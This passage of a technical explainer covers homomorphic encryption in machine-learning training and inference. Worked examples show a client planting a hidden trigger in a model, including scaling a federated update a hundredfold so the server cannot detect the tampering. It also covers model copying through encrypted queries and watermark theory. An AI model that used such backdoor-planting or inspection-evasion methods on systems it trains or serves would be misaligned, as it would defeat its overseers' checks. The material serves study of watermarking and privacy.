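The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It outputs 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The first input is an ordinary feature, and the second is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. An ordinary example is (1, 0) with label 1, and Alice's triggered example is (1, 1) with label −1.

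The starting weights are w = (0.2, 0), so the model ignores the second input and answers 1 to both examples. Training uses the squared loss, ½(score − label)², whose gradient is (score − label) × input. The learning rate, here 0.1, sets how far the weights move against the gradient. Write [v] for an encryption of v. Training on the triggered example then goes as follows:

1. Alice generates the keys, keeps the secret key, and sends the server the public key and the evaluation key.
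2. She encrypts the inputs, the label and the starting weights, and sends [1], [1], [−1], [0.2] and [0].
3. The server computes the score: [0.2] × [1] + [0] × [1] = [0.2].
4. It subtracts the label to get the error: [0.2] − [−1] = [1.2].
5. It multiplies the error by each input, which gives the gradient ([1.2], [1.2]).
6. It multiplies the gradient by 0.1 and subtracts the result from the weights: ([0.2] − [0.12], [0] − [0.12]) = ([0.08], [−0.12]).
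7. Alice decrypts the weights and reads w = (0.08, −0.12).

The triggered example now scores 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04, so the model answers −1, as Alice wanted. The ordinary example scores 0.08, so the model still answers 1.

The margin is small, though, and if the server trains on the ordinary example next, the first weight rises to 0.172 and the triggered score becomes positive again, at 0.052. Alternating between the two examples many times brings the weights close to (1, −2), where each example's score matches its label exactly. The server can do all of this without decrypting anything.

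### What the server can read

| Quantity | Value in the example | What Carol's server has |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and label | (1, 1) and −1 | Ciphertexts |
| Starting weights | (0.2, 0) | Ciphertexts |
| Score and error | 0.2 and 1.2 | Ciphertexts |
| Gradient | (1.2, 1.2) | Ciphertexts |
| New weights | (0.08, −0.12) | Ciphertexts |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | The number itself |
| Number of weights, examples and steps | 2, 1 and 1 | The numbers themselves |

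*GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) makes the same division between encrypted and public information for a neural network. The examples, labels, weights, gradients and all intermediate values stay encrypted, while the network's layout, training schedule and settings are public. The server usually knows the random distribution from which the starting weights are drawn, but not their values.

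Engineers often stop training when the error on held-out data stops falling, but a server that can't read the error can't respond to it. Under encryption, the parties must fix the number of steps in advance, or the key holder must tell the server when to stop. *Secure Federated Transfer Learning* (2018) uses the second method. Two parties train on each other's encrypted values, and one signals the other once the loss has converged. The timing of that signal reveals a little about the data.

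CSIRO's *Encrypted-Data-Based Trainer*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, lists this lack of visibility as a drawback because data scientists may struggle to find and correct mislabelled examples after encryption. This helps Alice, who mislabelled her trigger set on purpose, but it also means she can't tell whether the model has learned the trigger until she decrypts something.

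### From two weights to a neural network

With CKKS, the server would keep both weights in one ciphertext and both inputs in another. Multiplying them slot by slot gives [(0.2, 0)]. The server then rotates this by one place to get [(0, 0.2)] and adds the two, which puts the score, 0.2, in both slots. Each further rotation and addition doubles the number of values summed, so adding up 32 slots takes five rotations.

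*ReBoot* handles entire weight matrices this way, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of ciphertexts and hardly at all on the number of weights inside them. On the same computer, one training step took 198 seconds for a network with a single unit in each layer and 190 seconds for one with 32 hidden units.

Levels are in shorter supply than slots. Each step of the two-weight model requires three multiplications in succession: weights by inputs, error by inputs, and gradient by learning rate. *ReBoot* gives its smallest network 24 levels but reserves 16 of them for bootstrapping, the operation that restores used levels. The remaining eight would be enough for two steps of the two-weight model, but *ReBoot*'s network uses all eight in one step, so the server has to bootstrap the weights after every update. Bootstrapping takes up to 86% of the running time.

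Neural networks also apply an activation function to each layer's scores before passing them on. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. This requires a comparison, which CKKS can't do directly because it only adds and multiplies. *ReBoot* instead uses the polynomial z² + z, which uses up one level.

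The polynomial only loosely approximates ReLU. At z = −2 it gives 2, where ReLU gives 0, and at z = 3 it gives 12, where ReLU gives 3. Large values can therefore grow quickly from step to step. When Mihara trained an unencrypted network with this polynomial on a breast cancer dataset, all ten runs diverged with one common method of scaling the inputs, although another method worked. Under encryption, values must also stay within the range that bootstrapping can handle, and the server can't detect when they leave it.

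The output layer poses a similar problem. Classifiers usually turn their final scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which uses exponentials and a division. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (Chiang, 2025) replaces softmax with the sigmoid function, which has well-studied polynomial approximations. *ReBoot* avoids the problem by using the squared loss. As in the two-weight example, the gradient of this loss is the prediction minus the label, and the subtraction uses no levels.

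Deeper networks are harder to train on encrypted data. The usual training method, backpropagation, carries the error back from the output through every layer, and each layer adds multiplications. *ReBoot* gives every hidden layer its own small classifier and trains the layer on that classifier's error, so no error has to pass between layers. By *ReBoot*'s formulas, a network with ten hidden layers needs 31 successive multiplications per step with this method, compared with 53 for backpropagation.

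The errors in CKKS also accumulate, because its bootstrapping restores levels without removing noise. In *ReBoot*'s tests on handwritten digits, the precision of the weights fell sharply after the first bootstrapping and then stayed stable, with errors around 10⁻¹¹. Mihara found larger errors. After 1,000 encrypted updates, some weights differed from those of an unencrypted copy by as much as 0.0066, though the two models were almost equally accurate. Neither study planted a trigger. Encrypted training that reproduces ordinary accuracy this closely should also reproduce a trigger, but such errors would disrupt a trigger with a thin margin first.

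### Time, memory and accuracy

The most complete measurements use MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits that Gu and colleagues used for their bright-pixel trigger, with the images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels.

| Network | Hardware | Time per update | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReBoot*, one hidden layer of 32 units | Two server processors | 190 seconds | 76 GB | 94.6%, from unencrypted runs |
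| *ReBoot*, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units | Two server processors | 630 seconds | 181 GB | 96.4%, from unencrypted runs |
| Mihara, one hidden layer of 32 units | One desktop processor | 146 seconds | Not reported | 90.35% |
| Mihara, the same network | One graphics card | 3 seconds | Not reported; the card has 24 GB | 90.35% |

The accuracies in the table aren't directly comparable. *ReBoot* first checked that encrypted and unencrypted training gave matching results on MNIST, then ran its accuracy experiments without encryption to save time, using all 60,000 training images. Mihara trained under encryption but used only 4,800 images, passing over them ten times. The unencrypted copy of Mihara's network scored 90.41%, so encryption lowered its accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. Mihara's comparison used one run from one set of starting weights.

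The run took 49 minutes on the graphics card, compared with almost 41 hours on the processor. At the same speed per image, 50 passes over the full training set would take about 51 hours on the card. Mihara's unencrypted version of that longer schedule reached 95%. The network has only about 6,600 weights, and an ordinary laptop can train a network that size in seconds or minutes.

Encryption also makes the model much bigger. As ordinary 32-bit numbers, 6,600 weights take up about 26 kilobytes. *ReBoot*'s encrypted version of this network takes up 52 megabytes, partly because it also stores a running average of past gradients for each layer.

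These running times depend on the level of security. The usual target is 128 bits, meaning that the best known attack needs about 2¹²⁸ operations. *ReBoot* notes that two earlier systems saved time by using 80 bits or less. But Mihara estimates that *ReBoot*'s released settings provide between 121 and 122 bits, not the intended 128, because they use a secret key in which most entries are zero. The attacks behind that estimate need an impossible amount of memory, so they don't threaten Alice's trigger in practice. Still, *ReBoot*'s times are for slightly weaker encryption than Mihara's.

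### What size of model is feasible

Training from start to finish under encryption is currently feasible for small, fully connected networks. The largest network in *ReBoot* has three hidden layers and fewer than 40,000 weights, and needs 214 GB of memory. *ReBoot* leaves convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, to future work.

A ciphertext with Mihara's settings holds 32,768 numbers, enough for every weight in the digit network's first layer. A billion-parameter language model contains many matrices of around 2,048 by 2,048 weights, and each would fill 128 ciphertexts. The server would have to multiply and refresh these ciphertexts at every step, through many more layers than the digit network has.

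The server can work with larger models if it trains only a small part of them. In transfer learning, engineers take a network already trained on a large dataset, freeze most of it, and train new final layers for their own task. In *HETAL*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained such layers on data encrypted with CKKS. Training took between 567 and 3,442 seconds (under an hour) on each of five standard datasets, and the models were as accurate as those trained without encryption. Chiang similarly uses a frozen image network to turn pictures into lists of features, then trains a small network on the encrypted features.

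This shortcut restricts Alice's choice of trigger. The new layers receive only the features that the frozen network produces. If a single bright pixel barely changes those features, the new layers can't learn to react to it, however many triggered examples Alice provides. She needs a trigger that clearly changes the features, and she can test for this on her own computer before encrypting anything.

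Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, went further and adapted Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices alongside them. Remote computers do most of the arithmetic, using the model's public weights on encrypted data and gradients, while the data owner directs the training from a machine that doesn't need an expensive graphics card. Alice has to communicate with the remote computers throughout training, whereas in *ReBoot* and Mihara's system she can send her data, disconnect, and come back for the finished model.

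### Encrypting only the updates

In federated learning, the clients train on readable models and encrypt only their updates, so the only computation Carol's server does under encryption is averaging those updates.

Suppose that Alice and Eva both start from w = (0.2, 0). Alice trains on her triggered example and gets the update (−0.12, −0.12). Eva trains on the ordinary example (1, 0) with label 1. Her score is 0.2 and her error is −0.8, so her update is (0.08, 0). If both count equally, the server computes

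½ × ([−0.12], [−0.12]) + ½ × ([0.08], [0]) = ([−0.02], [−0.06]).

Adding this to the old weights gives (0.18, −0.06). The triggered example now scores 0.12, so the model still outputs 1. Averaging has diluted Alice's trigger, so she will need more rounds or a larger share of the total weight before the model learns it.

The example also shows why the updates need encryption. A gradient is the error multiplied by the input, so if Carol could read the two equal numbers in (−0.12, −0.12), she would know that Alice's two inputs were equal and that the second was on. Updates from real networks mix many examples and layers, which makes the inputs harder to recover, but researchers have reconstructed training images from such updates, especially from small batches.

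Eva can make the same deduction without breaking any encryption. She reads the average, (−0.02, −0.06), because she needs it for the next round. She doubles it and subtracts her own update to get the other client's update, (−0.12, −0.12). With more clients, she would recover only the sum of the others' updates, but the second weight would still have moved. In this small model, only a triggered example can move that weight.

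The server does so little computation that it needs neither bootstrapping nor polynomial activations, and clients can use any network they can train on their own machines. But Alice must now train the model herself, at least on her share of the data. If she turned to Carol because she had no suitable computer, encrypted updates don't solve her problem. Encryption also prevents Carol from inspecting the updates for signs of tampering.

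*Secure Federated Transfer Learning* describes a scheme between these two arrangements. Two parties each have their own network and key pair. Each encrypts certain intermediate results and sends them to the other, which uses them to calculate its own gradients under encryption. Neither party can decrypt its gradients alone, because they are encrypted under the other's key. To have them decrypted without revealing them, a party adds a random number before sending them to the other party and subtracts it from the decrypted result. This keeps both parties' data private but requires them to exchange messages in every round.

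### Multiparty computation and functional encryption

Secure multiparty computation lets several servers compute on data that none of them can read. One common method is to split each number into random shares. To share the pixel value 1 between two servers, Alice could give 62 to the first and 36 to the second, since 62 + 36 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. Each share on its own is a random number. The servers can add shared numbers without talking to each other, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

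Secret sharing is usually much faster than homomorphic encryption because the servers work with ordinary numbers, and it can also handle comparisons such as those in ReLU. SecureML (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) trains neural networks this way, using two servers. The trigger stays secret only as long as the servers don't collude. If Carol runs both servers, or persuades the other operator to cooperate, she can add the shares together and read everything. With homomorphic encryption, Alice doesn't need a second operator.

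Functional encryption allows the server to read some results. The holder of a master key issues a key for a particular function, and whoever has that key can apply the function to a ciphertext and learn the result, but nothing else about the data. Carol could, for example, receive a key for computing the score with the current weights, then read the score and continue the training in readable form.

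For a trigger, this gives away too much. In the two-weight example, Carol knows the starting weights (0.2, 0) and sees the score 0.2. Call Alice's inputs x₁ and x₂. Then 0.2x₁ = 0.2, so x₁ = 1. After the update, the weights are (0.08, −0.12) and the score is −0.04, so

0.08x₁ − 0.12x₂ = −0.04,

and x₂ = 1. Two keys have revealed the complete triggered input. An image with 196 pixels has more unknowns, but a first layer of 32 units produces 32 scores each time the image comes up. Seven visits would give Carol 224 equations, which could be enough to reconstruct it. A designer would have to limit the keys or add noise to the scores to prevent this.

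### Encrypting the weights after training

The finished model can also expose the data. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, trained a neural network to reconstruct training images from the weights of classifiers whose final layers had learned from very few examples. For digit classifiers trained on ten images, the attack produced a close match to one of the images 43% of the time, at a threshold where only 1% of attempts would match an unrelated set by chance. With 40 images, the rate fell to 5%. Adding enough noise during training to stop the attack lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points.

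Maciazek and Allison later revised the paper under the title *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* and proposed encryption as an alternative defence. Their scheme encrypts the newly trained weights and leaves the inputs readable, whereas homomorphic schemes for classification normally encrypt the inputs. With the two-weight model, a server would receive the input (1, 1) and compute 1 × [0.08] + 1 × [−0.12] = [−0.04]. The server could read neither the weights nor the answer, which only the holder of the secret key could decrypt.

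This changes who sees the weights only once the model is in use. The encryption comes after training, so it hides nothing from whoever trains the model. Alice could combine it with encrypted training by leaving the finished weights encrypted and decrypting only the answers. A thief who copied the encrypted weights could not use the model without her key. But Alice would have to decrypt every answer for every user, which makes the approach impractical for a model she wants to sell.

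| Approach | Who can decrypt | What the trainer can read | Who sees the finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | Alice | The network's layout, the settings and the amount of data | Alice, and anyone she gives the model to |
| Encrypted updates, one shared key | Every client | The size of the updates and who sent them | Every client |
| Encrypted updates, key split among clients | All clients together | The size of the updates and who sent them | Every client, after joint decryption |
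| Multiparty computation | Nobody alone; colluding servers can combine their shares | The network's layout and random-looking shares | Whoever receives all shares of the weights |
| Functional encryption | The master-key holder; the trainer can read permitted results | Scores, and after enough steps possibly the inputs | The trainer |
| Weights encrypted after training | The holder of the secret key | Everything | The trainer and the key holder, but not the server that runs the model |

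## Classifying encrypted inputs

After training, the same encryption can hide a model's inputs from the server that runs it. In the usual arrangement, the server can read the weights, and only the user's data arrive encrypted. Suppose the server runs the two-weight model after long training, when its weights are close to (1, −2). A user wants to classify the triggered input (1, 1):

1. The user generates the keys, keeps the secret key, and sends the server the evaluation key and the ciphertexts [1] and [1].
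2. The server multiplies each ciphertext by the matching weight and adds the results: 1 × [1] + (−2) × [1] = [−1].
3. The user decrypts the score, −1, and reads the label from its sign.

For the ordinary input (1, 0), the server would receive [1] and [0] and return [1]. It does the same two multiplications and one addition for either input, so the running time doesn't reveal which one it received. A network with ten classes produces ten encrypted scores. Finding the largest requires comparisons, which CKKS can only approximate, so the server can return all ten scores and let the user find the largest.

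The server can't tell whether the input carried a trigger, even if it planted the trigger itself, because IND-CPA security holds even when the attacker knows the two messages that might have been encrypted. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists what remains visible, including the size of the input, the model's architecture and the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a language model generates.

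### Speed and accuracy

*CryptoNets* (Dowlin, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2016) started this line of work by converting trained neural networks into a form that a cloud service can apply to encrypted data. Its digit classifier was 99% accurate on MNIST and made more than 51,000 predictions an hour on a single PC.

That figure is a throughput, which is a poor measure of how long one user waits, because servers often process many images together. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image classifier, took 936 seconds to process a batch of 32 images, or 29 seconds per image. Batches of 512 reduced the time to about 9 seconds per image, but a whole batch then takes more than an hour. Encryption lowered the accuracy of ResNet-20 from 92.8% to 92.2%, and that of the deeper ResNet-34 from 76.5% to 74.4%.

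Better hardware and software have shortened the time it takes to classify an encrypted image. *NPUFHE* (Changke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran ResNet-20 on one encrypted image in 9.87 seconds, using a single Ascend chip of the kind that data centres already use for ordinary AI. *DuetFHE* (Changke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified two encrypted images together in 0.65 seconds on one consumer graphics card. The version of ResNet-20 in *DuetFHE* squares its values where the ordinary network would use ReLU, so it needs much less computation under encryption.

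Language models are slower. Using several graphics cards, Jayashankar and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a small model from 2018, in 8.8 seconds, while Llama3-8B took 43 seconds to process a prompt and produce its first token. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* reports a time that works out to about six minutes for a 128-token prompt on a single H100 card. Classifying is still far more practical than training under encryption, because it takes one pass through the network and the weights are not encrypted.

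A trigger should survive all this if the model's owner prepares for it. In *DuetFHE*, the encrypted ResNet-20 scores differed from the unencrypted ones by at most a few millionths of their size, which would change an answer only if two classes were almost tied. With BERT-Base the largest error was almost 2%, so a trigger with a thin margin would be less likely to survive. Replacing the activation functions is riskier because it usually means retraining the network. Alice would have to include her trigger set in the retraining, then check that the new network still reproduces it.

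### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Encrypted inputs also have a theoretical use. Watermarks conflict with defences against hostile inputs, because an owner wants trigger inputs that a thief can't neutralise, while a defender wants to neutralise all such inputs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every learning task allows at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. It uses homomorphic encryption to show that transferable attacks can occur.

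A learning task here supplies random inputs, each with one of two possible labels as its correct label. Some training procedure of limited size must be able to find a classifier with an error rate of at most ε. The definitions are games in which Alice sends a list of queries and Bob must handle them.

To watermark a model, Alice trains it to have error at most ε and gives it to Bob, who plays the thief, together with her queries. The watermark works if Bob can't distinguish the queries from ordinary inputs and gets more than a fraction 2ε of them wrong. Someone with Alice's computing power must also be able to train a model from scratch that gets at most a fraction 2ε wrong. With ε = 1% and 1,000 queries, the thief makes more than 20 mistakes and the independent developer at most 20. Because there are only two labels, a mistake is the same as a match with the wrong label in a trigger set.

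In an **adversarial defence**, Bob trains the model and shows it to Alice, who now plays the attacker and replies with queries. Bob must raise an alarm whenever his model gets a fraction of more than 7ε of Alice's queries wrong, and he must stay silent on ordinary inputs.

In a **transferable attack**, Alice sends Bob queries without supplying a model or seeing his. Bob has enough computing power to learn the task to error ε, but whatever method he uses, he gets more than a fraction 2ε of her queries wrong. He also can't distinguish them from ordinary inputs. Nobody has planted a backdoor in his model, so these queries aren't triggers in the sense used so far.

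The theorem measures computing power by the number of logic gates in a player's circuit. If S gates are enough to learn the task, at least one of these exists:

- a watermark that Alice can make with S gates, secure against thieves with fewer than about √S/log S
- a defence that Bob can run with about S gates, secure against attackers with fewer than about √S/log S
- a transferable attack in which both players have S gates.

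If learning the task takes 10¹² gates, the weaker player in the first two cases has fewer than a million, ignoring constants. Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that a defender facing an attacker with computing budget T should use about T² computation. For watermarks, some gap is unavoidable because a thief with as much computing power as Alice could discard her model and train a new one, which the definition requires to pass the test.

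### How the proof works

The proof treats watermarking as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Alice chooses a circuit that produces both a model and queries, and Bob chooses one that answers the queries or raises an alarm. There are finitely many circuits of a given size, so the game has an equilibrium, a pair of possibly randomized strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

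If Bob does well at equilibrium, he can turn his strategy into a defence. He trains a model f, shows it to the attacker, and runs his equilibrium strategy on f and the queries the attacker sends back. He raises the alarm if the strategy says to, or if its answers differ from f's on many queries. The strategy's answers are mostly right, so if f is often wrong, the two will often disagree.

If Alice does well instead, no Bob limited to a small circuit can answer her queries. She has a watermark if some circuit of size S can answer them, and a transferable attack otherwise.

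The square root comes from the random strategies. An equilibrium strategy may mix a huge number of circuits, but a result by Lipton and Young on large games lets a player approximate it with far fewer. For circuits of size s, s of them are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and together they contain about s² gates. The theorem covers only a certain share of input lengths, not every sufficiently large one.

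### A task built from ciphertexts

The homomorphic construction starts from a simple task in which the inputs are points on a circle, and a secret line through the centre divides them into two halves with opposite labels. A learner given m labelled points can estimate the line with an error of about 1/m.

Głuch and colleagues then encrypt half of the examples. Each encrypted example consists of the ciphertext of a random point and the ciphertext of its label. The other points and their labels stay readable. To classify an encrypted point, a player must return an encryption of the correct label. Neither player needs the secret key for this, because both can learn the line from the readable examples and use Evaluate to apply it to a ciphertext, as the server did with the two-weight model.

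Alice's attack has four steps:

1. She collects about 1/ε readable examples and fits a line, which has error at most ε.
2. She picks a random point close to where her line crosses the circle, within an angle of about ε.
3. She encrypts that point.
4. She tosses a coin and sends either this ciphertext or a random readable point.

Bob may use more computing power than Alice, on the order of 1/ε² versus her 1/ε, but his error is still at least about 10ε². With ε = 0.01, Alice needs around 100 examples, and Bob's line is wrong on at least 0.1% of the circle, so he makes one mistake in 1,000 on ordinary data. But Alice's encrypted points all come from a zone covering about 1% of the circle. Bob's errors lie inside that zone, so he gets about 10% of the encrypted points wrong. Since Alice sends an encrypted point only half the time, his overall error is about 5%, which is above the 2% limit.

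If Bob could read the points, he would notice them clustering around the boundary and raise the alarm. He can calculate an encrypted point's distance from his line, but the result is also encrypted. IND-CPA security makes the ciphertext of a boundary point indistinguishable from that of any other point. The readable queries are random, and half of all queries are encrypted, as in the ordinary data. Bob could also design his circuit to treat points near the line differently under encryption, but a point's closeness to the line doesn't show which side it is on.

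Alice doesn't know the right answers either, because her line may be less accurate than Bob's. She only knows that the questions are hard.

The task is very artificial, since ordinary datasets aren't half made up of ciphertexts with encrypted labels. Głuch and colleagues point out that it also falls outside the theorem's setting, which assumes one label per input. Encryption is random, so an encrypted input has many correct answers. The construction makes it plausible that the third option is needed, but it doesn't prove this for ordinary classification. The theorem also doesn't identify which of the three options a real task, such as reading digits, allows.

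### Why the attack needs cryptography

In the other direction, Głuch and colleagues also prove that a task with a transferable attack yields an EFID pair if Bob's size limit is at least Alice's. An EFID pair is two distributions that can be sampled efficiently and are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable.

The two distributions are those of ordinary inputs and of the queries that Alice's circuit generates. By the definition of the attack, Bob can't tell the queries from ordinary inputs. The distributions must still differ, because a classifier that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs misclassifies more than a fraction 2ε of the queries. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore tell them apart.

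Cryptographers can normally use an EFID pair to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. They can then use the generator to build encryption. But sampling the pair here requires access to the task's data, which the standard construction doesn't allow, and Głuch and colleagues leave open whether a generator follows. A task with a transferable attack must still be computationally hard in a way that many simple tasks aren't.

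The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is one measure of how simple a class of classifiers is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The VC dimension of lines through the centre of a circle is 2. Two points a quarter-turn apart can receive all four combinations of labels as the line rotates. With three points, each label flips twice during a full rotation, so at most six combinations occur, but shattering requires all eight.

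Głuch and colleagues show that if the class of classifiers has VC dimension at most d, Bob has a defence of size polynomial in d/ε that works even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. This rules out a transferable attack on a Bob of that size. Intuitively, with enough examples, all classifiers in the class that fit the training data agree on nearly all ordinary inputs, so if two of them disagree on many of Alice's queries, those queries can't be ordinary.

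The circle task therefore has a defence when its inputs aren't encrypted. This result doesn't cover the encrypted task, because the correct answer to a ciphertext depends on the decryption key as well as the line, and Bob can't see where his candidate lines disagree.

Low VC dimension doesn't rule out watermarks, and Głuch and colleagues construct a task that has both a watermark and a defence. However, the watermark is weak because Alice uses on the order of d/ε gates, while the thief is limited to d/100. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, Alice uses about 100,000 gates and the thief can use at most 10.

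### Copying a model through encrypted queries

A server that can't see triggers in encrypted queries also can't see other misuse, such as someone copying the model. In the two-weight model, the query (1, 0) returns 1 and the query (0, 1) returns −2, so two encrypted queries reveal both weights, including the one that responds to the trigger. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* copies a medical score with four inputs and a constant term in the same way, recovering every coefficient to within about 10⁻¹³ with five encrypted queries.

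Copying is harder if the model is a neural network and the user receives only labels. In 2023, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues attacked a two-layer digit classifier built with Concrete-ML, an open-source library for encrypted classification (*Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples*). The attacker knew the architecture and had 1,000 labelled images. They brightened the pixels of each digit by four different amounts, encrypted the resulting 4,000 images, sent them to the server, and trained a copy on the server's answers and the original images.

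The abstract reports 5,000 queries and a 7% loss of accuracy. The copy was trained on 5,000 images, but the attacker already had labels for 1,000 of them, so there were fewer than 5,000 queries. The original was 96% accurate, and the paper gives the copy's accuracy as 88% in one passage and 89% in another. The two models were tested on different images, because Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the copy on the original's training set. They don't report the accuracy of a model trained only on the 1,000 labelled images. MNIST is easy enough that such a model might come close to the copy, so it's unclear how much the queries contributed.

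The paper's argument about defences is stronger than its experiment. An ordinary service can look for suspicious customers by checking whether their successive queries are unusually similar. Under encryption, the server can still compute the similarity, but only the customer can decrypt the result. Other defences add noise to the model's confidence scores without changing the label, but the server can't determine where to add the noise if it can't read the scores.

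Studies from before and after this one also found that encryption doesn't prevent copying, but the number of queries needed varies enormously with the model, how exact the copy must be, and above all what the customer sees. *HE-OFT* considers a final layer that works on 768 features computed by the customer. In hybrid systems, the server uses homomorphic encryption for only part of the network, and the customer helps compute the rest. In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) exploited this by altering intermediate values during the calculation. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) attacks hybrid systems that try to protect the model by shuffling each layer's outputs before the customer sees them.

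| Work | Model | What the customer sees | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* | Linear score with four inputs | The score | 5 |
| *HE-OFT* | Final linear layer with 768 features | Scores | 769 |
| *HE-OFT* | The same layer | Labels only | 12,000 to 200,000 |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Two-layer digit classifier | Labels only | 4,000, for an approximate copy |
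| *Shuffling is Not Enough* | ResNet-20 with 270,000 weights | Shuffled outputs of each layer | 5,712 |
| Chen and Fan | ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights | Labels, plus a part in the calculation | About 500 million |

A server can make copying harder by returning only labels and limiting the number of queries per customer, neither of which requires it to read anything. Giving wrong answers at random helps less. By *HE-OFT*'s formula, answering a quarter of all queries wrongly multiplies the effort of copying by about 32 times a logarithmic factor, and honest customers get the wrong answers too.

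Copying also threatens Alice's watermark. A copy trained on the answers to brightened digits was never trained on her trigger inputs, so it may well not reproduce their labels. But if a thief offers a stolen model that still contains her watermark as an encrypted service, the encryption helps her. Trent can send the service her trigger inputs without the thief recognising them and giving evasive answers. Chaturvedi and colleagues make the same point about fingerprints, which are inputs near a model's decision boundaries that an owner uses to identify copies without having planted anything.

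## A watermark hidden from the server in federated learning

Alice's plan to watermark a model that Carol's server averages but cannot read comes from a scheme that Yang and colleagues released in 2022 and published in a journal in December 2023. It builds on a conference paper by some of the same researchers, *Secured federated learning model verification* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2021), in which a client trains noise patterns into a federated model under encryption.

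### Why a client adds the watermark

When the server can read the model, it is the obvious party to add a watermark, because it has the combined model after every round and averaging doesn't dilute what it adds. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) describes a 2021 method by Tekgul and colleagues in which the server retrains the combined model on a secret trigger set.

Carol's server has only ciphertexts. It could in principle retrain the encrypted model, but this is slow even for tiny networks. The method wouldn't suit Alice anyway, because a server that trains on its own trigger set knows the trigger. The survey *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (2023) concluded that homomorphic encryption suits watermarks added by clients, who can read the model, and listed watermarking by the server as an unsolved problem.

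Yang and colleagues therefore give the job to one client, the initiator. In our example this is Alice.

### Building the trigger set from two keys

Alice generates two secret keys, a location key and a classification key. The location key sets the order in which she fills positions in an image with patches of noise. Each time she fills another position, she gets a new trigger image, and the classification key gives its label.

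Suppose an image has four positions for patches, the location key is 3, 1, 4, 2, and the classification key is 7, 0, 7, 4. The trigger set is then:

| Step | Positions filled with noise | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 1 and 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 3, 1, 4 and 2 | 4 |

Neighbouring images differ by one patch but can have different labels. A network that never trained on the set tends to treat such similar images alike, so it is unlikely to output the labels 7, 0, 7, 4 by chance. Smaller patches allow more positions and therefore more possible keys.

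### Non-ambiguity

If Eva could produce a second trigger set that the same model reproduces, Trent would have two claims of ownership and no way to choose between them. Researchers call this an ambiguity attack. A watermarking scheme is non-ambiguous if any efficient attacker without the owner's key has at most a negligible probability of forging a key that passes verification.

This differs from non-replicability, which concerns an attacker who has seen triggered inputs and wants to make more. Suppose Trent carelessly shows Eva all of Alice's trigger images during a dispute. Eva could then present those images elsewhere as her own, even if she could not have forged a set from scratch.

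Unless Trent requires a commitment made before the model's release, Eva could pick a location key and copy the model's outputs into her classification key. She would then avoid having to match every label by luck, as an attacker who picks both keys blindly must. The prescribed way of building images restricts which images she can use, but it doesn't show that she chose her labels before seeing the model's outputs.

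### One round of training

Each round is ordinary federated averaging on updates encrypted with CKKS, except for what Alice does on her own machine. She trains on both her ordinary data and her trigger set. Before encrypting her update, she multiplies it by N/n, where n is the number of her training examples and N is the total for all clients. Her update has weight n/N in the average, so the multiplication raises its weight to 1. Yang and colleagues call this gradient-enhanced embedding. According to *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, Liu and colleagues already scaled up updates in 2021, so the main addition in 2022 appears to be the trigger set that resists forgery.

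The two-weight model shows how much the scaling matters. Let 100 clients with equal amounts of data start from w = (0.2, 0). Alice trains on the triggered example (1, 1) with label −1, and the other 99 train on the ordinary example (1, 0) with label 1. As before, Alice's update is (−0.12, −0.12) and everyone else's is (0.08, 0). Alice multiplies hers by 100, and the server computes

(1/100) × [(−12, −12) + 99 × (0.08, 0)] = (−0.0408, −0.12).

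The new weights are (0.1592, −0.12), and the triggered example scores 0.0392. After a second round, the triggered example scores −0.085, so the model gives the answer Alice wants. The model still classifies the ordinary example correctly. Without the scaling, the same model would need almost 700 rounds to learn the trigger.

In the first round, 99 clients push the first weight up, but it falls from 0.2 to about 0.159 because the scaling makes Alice's single example count as much as all of theirs. Her update includes everything she learned that round, so the scaling also exaggerates the influence of any unusual ordinary data she has.

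A server that could read the updates would detect that one was 100 times larger than it should be. Encryption hides this from Carol, and an encrypted update takes up the same space whatever numbers it contains.

### Checking a suspected copy

Trent tests a suspected copy by querying it on the trigger set, so he can check a model even if the thief offers it only as an online service.

The queries are easy to recognise, however, because images filled with patches of noise don't look like digits or photographs. A thief could screen for them and return random labels, but would have to avoid doing the same to the unusual or damaged images that real customers send.

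### The 2022 experiments

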